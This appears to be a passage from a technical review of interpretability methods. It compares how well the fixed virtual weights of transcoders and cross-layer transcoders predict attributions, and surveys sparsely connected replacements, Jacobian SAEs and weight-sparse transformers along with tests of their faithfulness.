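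The transcoders for such a study already exist. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection from Google for the Gemma 3 models. It includes transcoders with about 16,000 and 256,000 features for every layer, and an intermediate size for four layers of each model. The two smallest models also have CLTs with about 256,000 and 512,000 features. Each size comes with more than one target for the number of active features, so a researcher could change the dictionary size while keeping sparsity roughly constant.

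Larger dictionaries would require more computation. Two layers with 16,384 features each have 268 million virtual weights between them, while two with 262,144 features each have 69 billion. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends considering the smaller size for circuit analysis because it requires less computation, even though the larger one allows a richer analysis. A study of agreement could reduce the computation by sampling target features and calculating only the weights into those.

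## Distance between layers

A study that sampled targets would also need sources at every distance from them. The CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer model have features in 17 layers, which form 136 pairs. Only 16 pairs are neighbours, and 78 are at least five layers apart. Virtual weights could predict attributions well between neighbouring layers and still fail for most of the connections in the model, because more can happen to a source's output the further it travels.

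### Routes across the attention layers

A source's output usually crosses one attention layer to reach a target in the next layer, and one more for each extra layer of distance. With 8 heads per layer, the output can cross each attention layer through any of the heads or stay in the residual stream. Ignoring token positions, this gives 9 routes across one attention layer and 9⁵, or 59,049, across five. At either distance, the virtual weight covers only the residual-direct route, which stays in the residual stream throughout.

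This counts routes and does not measure their strength. A head contributes almost nothing if it barely attends to the source's position, or if its OV matrix turns the source's vector into something the target doesn't read. Suppose that attention in each layer adds a fixed fraction of whatever arrives, always with the same sign. The residual-direct share of the edge then depends on that fraction at least as much as on the distance:

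| Attention layers crossed | Routes | Residual-direct share if each layer adds 5% | Share if each layer adds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 95% | 67% |
| 3 | 729 | 86% | 30% |
| 5 | 59,049 | 78% | 13% |

Neither fraction comes from a real model, and contributions of opposite sign could cancel. Evidence on strength is mixed. Wang found that most pairs of heads in GPT-2 small have weaker value connections than chance, which suggests that long chains of heads carry little. But Draye and colleagues needed more than forty heads to account for most of one connection in GPT-2, which suggests that many weak routes can add up.

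### Later layers write larger vectors

Distance can also distort the ranking along the residual-direct path. In many language models, the magnitude of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues see this in their own model and describe a conjecture that the growth lets a layer write new information at a larger magnitude instead of erasing the old. Normalisation then divides the whole stream by a larger number, which shrinks the old information. Later layers have to amplify any old information that needs to stay readable.

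This growth matters when a ranking of one target's inputs includes sources from different layers. If every decoder vector has length 1, the growth must appear in the activations. Suppose features in layer 12 typically write vectors twice as long as those in layer 2, and one source in each layer matches the target's encoder vector equally well. The two virtual weights are equal, but the later source typically contributes twice as much, so a ranking by raw weight places early sources too high. If the decoder vectors keep their natural lengths, the weights include the difference.

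### How a CLT changes the distance

The virtual weight of a CLT feature sums several decoder vectors that travel different distances. A source in layer 3 writes five times before a target in layer 8 reads the stream, so its first vector crosses five attention layers and its last crosses one. With 8 heads per layer, the pair has 66,429 routes, of which five are residual-direct. If the five vectors made equal residual-direct contributions and attention added 50% at each layer, the residual-direct share would be 25%, compared with 13% for a per-layer feature at the same distance.

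A CLT could therefore make agreement fall more slowly as the distance between layers grows, but how much more slowly depends on which layers its features write to. It would not help for a feature that writes only to its own layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features write mainly to one layer or a few, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fall somewhere in between.

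Adding up decoder vectors can also magnify interference. If a source writes in nearly the same direction at five layers, its weight to a target beyond those layers is about five times as large as it would be from one write, whether or not the connection is useful. The largest weights into a late target could then come from many irrelevant features in early layers.

CLTs also shorten the paths in attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which should continue with "Denmark". The average path from the prompt's tokens to the output, weighted by influence, had 2.3 edges with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The per-layer graph included a path of length 7 consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to follow and means that a single missing feature no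 longer breaks the path.

The collapse may also hide part of the computation. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. None of this appears in the CLT's graph. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the model itself works this way, the CLT is unfaithful to the model's mechanism.

A CLT's virtual weights can also count indirect effects as direct ones. In the original model, activity in the layer-2 MLP may cause some of the activity in the layer-3 MLP. A CLT feature in layer 1 can reconstruct both with two decoder vectors. The layer-3 vector then counts as a direct contribution from the feature, even though the effect passed through layer 2 in the original model. The CLT's weights could predict its attributions well over long distances because it has moved intermediate steps into its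 fixed decoder vectors.

### The incentive to take shortcuts

The training loss can reward a CLT for leaving out such steps. In the loss that Ameisen and colleagues use, the sparsity penalty on a feature depends on its activation times the length of its decoder vectors when they are concatenated into a single vector. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a concatenated length of 2 if they belong to one feature, but a total length of 4 if they belong to four separate features. The penalty then applies tanh, which levels off at 1 and so widens the gap. If each feature's activation times the scaling constant is 1, the penalty is 0.96 for the single feature and 3.05 for the four features together.

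The CLTs of Zhuo and colleagues that keep a fixed number of features active have a similar bias. Each active feature counts once toward that number, however many layers it writes to. The CLTs keep the features with the highest activation times the same joined length, so writing to more layers makes a feature more likely to be kept.

A network small enough to check by hand illustrates the danger. It has three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, each either 0 or 1. Its two layers compute

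$$m = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad n = \text{ReLU}(m+c-1),$$

so *m* is 1 if *a* and *b* are both 1, and *n* is 1 if all three inputs are. A faithful transcoder has one feature for *m* in the first layer and one for *n* in the second, with a virtual weight of 1 between them.

A CLT can do the same job with two features in the first layer:

$$P = \text{ReLU}(a+b+c-2), \qquad Q = \text{ReLU}(a+b-c-1).$$

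*P* writes both *m* and *n*, and *Q* writes only *m*. This shortcut reproduces the output of both layers on all eight possible inputs. It never needs more than one active feature, while the faithful version needs two when all three inputs are 1. Both versions reconstruct the output perfectly, but the shortcut has the lower penalty, so its loss is lower.

The CLT misdescribes how the network computes its answer. Erasing *m* after the first layer would reduce the network's *n* from 1 to 0, but the CLT would still predict 1 because *P* writes *n* directly. The shortcut's attributions still equal its activations times its fixed weights, so comparing weights with attributions could not reveal the missing step.

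Ameisen and colleagues hope that requiring a CLT to reconstruct every layer, not just the final output, will limit this kind of divergence, but the example shows that this isn't always enough. A stronger limit comes from what a single feature can compute. Because a feature's input is a weighted sum, a feature that is active for both 1+4 and 2+3 must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4. No feature can therefore recognise every sum equal to 5 in one step from features for the separate numbers. A CLT that skips the intermediate step has to use separate early features for different combinations. This takes few features with eight possible inputs but could take a huge number for ordinary language, though larger dictionaries have more room for them.

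Trained CLTs seem to shift some work to early layers, but far from all of it. When Zhuo and colleagues let a CLT for Qwen3-8B divide 360 active features among 36 layers, layer 3 received 13.8 on average, even though it is easy to reconstruct, and layer 36 received only 0.9. They attribute this to early features being able to write to all later layers with little extra overhead. But layer 16 received the most features, and from layer 5 to layer 27 the number of features had a correlation of 0.85 with how hard each layer was to reconstruct. These counts can't show whether the CLT omits any particular step.

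### Per-layer transcoders as a check

Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful even though their features cannot write to later layers, so a step that appears in a per-layer graph but not in a CLT's graph does not prove that the CLT took a shortcut. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained single-layer transcoders on a function that takes the absolute value of each input. When one input pattern made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that pattern, although the function doesn't treat it specially. Penalising differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the function's removed the false feature but left some of the others slightly distorted.

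Per-layer transcoders for language models have a related weakness. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the derivatives of transcoders for Gemma 3 4B with those of the MLPs they replace. Most of the match came from features that closely copy single neurons, and these account for almost none of the activity in early layers. A per-layer transcoder is therefore not a reliable check on a CLT when the two disagree about a path that starts in an early layer.

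Some direct paths may also be real, so a shortcut in a graph is not in itself evidence of an artifact of the transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues describe a graph of Gemma-2-2B for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". It contains a path from Dallas to Austin through Texas features, and other paths that connect the two directly.

CLTs also generally had better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders with about the same number of parameters, but Lindsey and colleagues leave open what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the model. They suggest that an MLP's output may be partly a linear function of its input, and that the connections capture this linear part. If so, per-layer transcoders with skip connections should have done about as well, but they did not.

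### Perturbing the graph and the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which may respond to a change differently from the original model. To measure this difference, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models in the same way at one token position, with attention patterns frozen in both. Some perturbations added a random direction or a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, and others changed an earlier feature. At each later layer, the researchers compared how far each model's activity had moved from its unperturbed state.

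One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal length, 37 degrees apart, would produce both figures, so the error at this distance could come from a difference in direction alone. Agreement became much worse over more layers.

Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on the direction of the change and much worse on its size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation explains the errors in size. In the original model, a perturbation that lengthens the residual stream also increases the number that normalisation divides it by, which dampens the effect. The local replacement model still divides by the old number. But normalisation is frozen for dictionaries of every size, so this alone doesn't explain why larger ones did worse.

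Per-layer transcoders scored about the same on direction as the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). One layer after the perturbation, their error was lower than the CLT's, but in the largest ones it grew slightly faster after several layers. Ameisen and colleagues think the CLT may have an advantage there because its paths are shorter.

These experiments test the prompt's graph against the model, not whether fixed weights predict the graph, and the two results can differ. Between neighbouring layers in Pythia, for example, activations and virtual weights determine each same-position edge up to normalisation, even if the transcoder is a poor copy of the MLP. The perturbation results still affect how useful a successful prediction is. A virtual weight could perfectly predict the attribution between features ten layers apart, but that attribution might still poorly predict the effect of changing the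 source feature.

### What the 0.72 correlation tests

Ameisen and colleagues found an average Spearman correlation of 0.72 across 20 prompts between influence and the effects of removing features. They measured each effect relative to the later feature's original activation. The average combines feature pairs at different distances, so it can't show whether prediction weakens with distance, and it doesn't involve virtual weights. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a large effect but little influence.

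Removing a source feature to test a direct edge almost always confirms the edge. Researchers subtract what the source wrote to the MLP outputs over a range of layers, then hold those outputs fixed. If the target reads the residual stream within that range and attention is frozen, nothing between the two features can change in response. The target's input therefore falls by the source's activation times the local derivative, which is how the graph defines the edge. For example, if the edge is 1.2 and the target's input is 3, removing the source leaves 1.8, apart from any change in normalisation.

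If the graph has feature A activating feature B, and B activating feature C, removing A almost automatically reduces B. The informative test is whether C also falls, because that depends on how the model's own MLPs respond to the change in B. In this experiment, Ameisen and colleagues held the MLP outputs fixed only up to two layers above the source, so later MLPs could respond. In their case studies, they usually perturb several features together and report the range of layers that gives the largest effect, which is a more lenient test.

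### Measuring agreement at each distance

No published study appears to have measured how agreement between virtual weights and attributions changes with the number of layers between two features. The nearest results concern the effects of removing features. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) compared several measures of similarity between sparse-autoencoder features with the effect of removing the earlier feature. By every measure, more similar pairs had larger effects on average. But the paper tested only neighbouring layers, and at least some of its measures, such as the correlation between activations, cannot be computed from weights alone.

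*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) covers longer distances in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Removing a feature from the first layer had a significant effect on about 200 to 215 features in each of the next five layers, and still affected 58 in the last layer, 17 layers away. Effects can therefore persist through a whole network, but they can pass through other features on the way, so this doesn't show that direct connections between distant layers remain strong.

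A proper measurement would compare each target with sources from one earlier layer at a time, to remove differences in how strongly layers write to the residual stream. It would also need to report the residual-direct share at each distance, because the correlation could fall either because attention contributes more or because activations become more uneven.

The main difficulty is that few sources are active at once. In the largest 18-layer CLT, each token has 88 active features spread over 17 layers, or about five per layer. A rank correlation over five unrelated items has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a single token would give almost no information. Averaging over 400 independent tokens for each distance would reduce the standard error to about 0.025.

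## Replacement models trained to have few fixed connections

Some researchers have tried to train features with fewer connections, rather than test how well existing virtual weights predict attributions. Dunefsky made an early attempt with a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder for the same MLP's output. The transcoder's training loss penalized the absolute size of every fixed connection from its features to the autoencoder's features. The resulting features often responded to several unrelated things, and the connections looked strange, so Dunefsky paused the work.

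### Masking virtual weights during training

A later experiment removed most of the connections. Turner and colleagues describe its design, the sparsely connected cross-layer transcoder (CLT), as a direct attempt to reduce interference. Its developer tried it on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, with two dictionaries at each layer, a CLT for the MLP outputs and a sparse autoencoder for the attention output.

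The dictionaries can run in two ways. In the ordinary pass, each one reads the original model's activity, so a target's input includes reconstruction errors as well as features. In the masked pass, the dictionaries no longer see the original activity, and each feature gets its input from earlier features through a mask. Leaving aside biases and normalisation, the activation of a target is

$$\tilde a_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_s M_{st}\,V_{st}\,\tilde a_s\Big),$$

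where $\sigma$ is the activation function and the sum covers the features of all earlier dictionaries. The mask $M_{st}$ is 0 or 1 and is the same for every text. The activations $\tilde a_s$ come from the masked pass itself, which works through the model one layer at a time. There are no error terms. The token embeddings are an exception to the masking, since every feature still reads them in full.

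The masked pass computes a target's input as the masked weights times the upstream activations, plus the embedding's contribution. Attention doesn't add a hidden route between MLP features, because its output has its own features. When the target is one of these attention features, the mask applies to the fixed weight through each head's OV matrix. The attention weights and normalisation factors come from a run of the original model, so the replacement, like an attribution graph, cannot explain why a head attends where it does.

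If the mask for a pair of features is 0, the source contributes nothing directly to the target on any prompt. An ordinary virtual weight rules out a direct contribution only if it is exactly zero. But the mask doesn't determine how the remaining sources rank, which still depends on their activations.

### Four terms in the loss

The developer gave each virtual weight a learnable number so that training could determine which connections to keep. A sigmoid function turned this number into a value between 0 and 1, and the developer kept the connection if the value was above one half. A hard cutoff has no useful gradient, so the backward pass used the sigmoid's gradient instead.

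The loss is a weighted sum of four terms:

$$\mathcal L = \alpha_1\,\mathcal L_{\text{recons}} + \alpha_2\,\tilde{\mathcal L}_{\text{recons}} + \alpha_3\,\mathcal L_{\text{faithful}} + \alpha_4\,\mathcal L_{\text{mask}}.$$

The first two loss terms penalise reconstruction error in the ordinary and masked passes. The third penalises differences between the two passes, and the fourth penalises the number of connections.

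Researchers want to read the masked pass, but training on it alone would be unstable, because early on its first layers would make large errors and feed them to all the later ones. The masked pass is also almost a complete model in its own right, so it could learn to reproduce the original model's activity by a different mechanism. The ordinary pass leaves less room for this because each dictionary has only one hidden layer and reads the original activity directly. A CLT can still take shortcuts in the ordinary pass, as the three-input example showed.

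### What happened on Pythia-70M

Reconstruction error fell as the median number of connections per feature rose, but it remained high, and the gap between the masked pass and ordinary dictionaries stopped shrinking after a point. A gap remains even when the mask keeps every connection, because the masked pass drops the error terms and mistakes build up from layer to layer. The developer considered adding the error terms back but worried that training might then enlarge them, since information from them could reach later features.

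Many features were also never active in about a million tokens of test text. Sparse connections were probably not the main cause, because ordinary dictionaries trained in the same way had a similar number of inactive features. However, even more features were inactive in the masked pass.

The developer examined the first three active features in each of four dictionaries, from a run with about 100 connections per feature. Eleven of the twelve features had a recognisable pattern, though some descriptions were tentative. The patterns included capitalised words after "of", function definitions, and newlines inside parentheses in code. Many of the connections also made sense. The developer doubted that they offered much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries, but did not compare the two. A clear benefit seemed likely only with fewer than about 20 connections per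 feature.

Feature splitting makes such a low number hard to reach. A target that responds to animals, for example, may need hundreds of connections from features for particular species. Adding a general feature doesn't fully solve this, because the model may use both the general direction and the specific ones.

The method also needs a mask entry for every pair of features, so doubling the size of the dictionaries quadruples the memory needed for the mask. The developer suggested using coactivation statistics to choose about 1,000 candidate sources for each target and learning masks only for those. Like other coactivation filters, this filter would probably exclude many strong inhibitors.

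### Penalising derivatives

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, penalise the effect that one feature has on another on each token. They train two sparse autoencoders together, one on an MLP's input and one on its output. The loss includes the absolute value of every derivative of an output feature with respect to an input feature. For a source $s$ and a target $t$ that are both active, this derivative is

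$$J_{st} = \sum_{\ell}\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,s}\cdot w_{\text{in}}^{\ell}\big)\,\phi'(z_\ell)\,\big(w_{\text{out}}^{\ell}\cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,t}\big).$$

The sum runs over the MLP's neurons. Each neuron $\ell$ reads direction $w_{\text{in}}^{\ell}$ and writes direction $w_{\text{out}}^{\ell}$, and $\phi'(z_\ell)$ is the slope of its activation function at its current input. The two products in brackets are fixed, but the slope changes with the text. If one neuron's fixed products multiply to 0.5 and another's to −0.5, the connection can be positive, negative or zero, depending on which of the two neurons are active.

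Each autoencoder keeps 32 features active per token, so at most 1,024 derivatives can be nonzero. This makes the penalty practical to compute, and training a pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder. On Pythia-410M, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives, with only a slight loss of reconstruction quality. It pushed derivatives close to zero but not exactly to zero, so a researcher must still choose a threshold to decide which features are connected.

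Farnik and colleagues repeated the training on a transformer with random weights. The derivatives were much less sparse, and the penalty helped less. This is good evidence that the sparsity comes partly from what the language model learned, and not only from the autoencoders.

They also checked whether a derivative, which describes a tiny change, predicts the effect of a large one. When they lowered an input feature's activation by 1 (the median activation was 2.5), the derivative almost exactly predicted the change in the output feature for 97.7% of pairs. They computed the derivative and made the change on the same token, with the other features unchanged. On another token, different neurons may be active and the derivative may differ, so the test doesn't show that the connection is fixed.

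### Keeping the same connections for every prompt

Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) test something closer to fixed connections in *SCALAR*. They rank the connections between two dictionaries by their average importance over a sample of text, keep the top *n* for every prompt, and measure how much the model's predictions change. They repeat this for many values of *n* and use the area under the resulting curve as the score; lower scores are better.

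In a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, Farnik and colleagues' autoencoders had a total score 8.54% lower than ordinary ones (lower is better). They did better in the two middle layers but 14% worse in the last. In the first layer their score was about seven times as high, probably because of poor tuning, but the scores there were too small to affect the total much. The overall gain may be modest because the penalty reduces the number of connections each token uses but still lets different tokens use different ones. The score also includes reconstruction error, so it can't be used to confirm this explanation.

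Fillingham and colleagues propose a different design, the Staircase SAE, in which each layer's dictionary contains all the features of earlier layers plus some new ones. A concept that persists through several layers can then keep the same feature. Across whole transformer blocks, this design improved the score by 63% when adjusted for the number of possible connections, but made the unadjusted score 29% worse. In the last block, the Staircase pair's unadjusted score is more than twice as high as the ordinary pair's, but its adjusted score is 89% better because it has 20 times as many possible connections. Fillingham and colleagues consider the adjusted score fairer, but for someone who has to read the connections, their number seems more important than the fraction of possible ones they represent.

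*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) trains a crosscoder, a dictionary whose features each reconstruct activity at many layers, to concentrate the input to each MLP neuron on a single feature. For each neuron, an extra penalty applies to all but the largest attribution, where a feature's attribution is its activation times its fixed weight into the neuron. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron in the second layer preserved 63% of the performance of the full reconstruction, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. But the largest feature can change from token to token, so a neuron with one important input at a time could still need a long list of fixed connections.

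### Making the language model itself sparse

All of these methods leave the language model unchanged. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train new models in which most weights are exactly zero. After every training step, they keep only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

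The sparse weights are individual entries in the model's matrices rather than virtual weights, but their sparsity also makes most virtual weights between neurons exactly zero. Suppose the residual stream has 1,000 channels, and each neuron reads from five and writes to five, chosen at random. A later neuron has only about a 2.5% chance of reading at least one of the channels that a given earlier neuron writes to. If they share no channel, the virtual weight between them is zero and they don't interfere.

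Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task with every other component fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. Removing only the circuit's components badly damaged performance on the task.

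The quotation-mark circuit is simple enough to understand almost completely. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues think someone could have worked out the circuit from the weights without examples of the task. They are less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied in detail. The main components of one, which tracks how deeply lists are nested, have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

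The nesting circuit did correctly predict behavior on new prompts. It averages a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should weaken the signal and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The complete sparse model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add some evidence by finding that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights they tested in sparse models could be interpreted individually, unlike those in dense models.

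Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ordinary ones.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and these looked interpretable. But several tests showed that the circuits could misrepresent what the full model does.

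One test used a nonsense task: continuing a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task of choosing "she" or "he" needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was harder. But if the search only recovered mechanisms the model really uses, it should not have found a small circuit for the nonsense task at all.

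Some pruned circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the full model. In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name when choosing a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, and the circuit still succeeded because the search had kept only components that were active on names. Other nodes responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model. For example, one was active on questions in the circuit but did not distinguish questions from statements in the full model.

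The circuits failed most seriously on new prompts. In sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first name. All the prompts used in the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that performed well. When both names had the same gender, many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun. The full model gave it 0.81 on average, so it could not have been relying on the second name in this way.

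Part of the problem comes from normalisation. Removing most of the model reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation magnifies what remains, and a few weak contributions can determine the answer. Holding the normalisation at its original values led to much larger circuits, which handled the new prompts better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one.

Drori's search set removed components to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages might have given more faithful ones. Drori also stresses that the results show a flaw in the search, not in training with sparse weights; the sparse model's weights are its real weights regardless of the search results.

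### Testing the connections against the original model

A sparsely connected CLT differs in this respect because its mask is not part of the language model. Like Drori's search, its training uses a learned mask to reach a low error with few connections. But it has less room to do so without being faithful to the language model, since one mask must work for all text and the replacement must reconstruct every layer. Turner and colleagues still warn that making weights sparse is not the same as preserving what a model does.

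A first check would be to run the dictionaries on the original activity and add up the contributions that the mask removes, since they are still present in the original model. With 60 active sources whose masked connections are worth 0.05 each, the total would be 3 if they all have the same sign, or typically about 0.4 if the signs are random. Changing a source in the original model would then show whether the targets that the mask disconnects from it stay the same.

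Gao and colleagues ran a related check on a sparse model trained alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps, called bridges, between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model's probability of producing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect in the expected direction. These results suggest that the two models share some representations, but the experiments did not test whether the sparse model's connections between channels match the ordinary model's.

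Another option is to use the model's own neurons as the units, so that the connections come from its own matrices. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the MLP output. This gave predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, although the reconstruction error was much higher. Low reconstruction error is therefore an unreliable sign that a replacement preserves the model's behaviour. However, neurons' weaker activations often mix unrelated meanings, and in graphs with 10 to 100 active units per layer, neurons had lower replacement scores than Google's transcoders.
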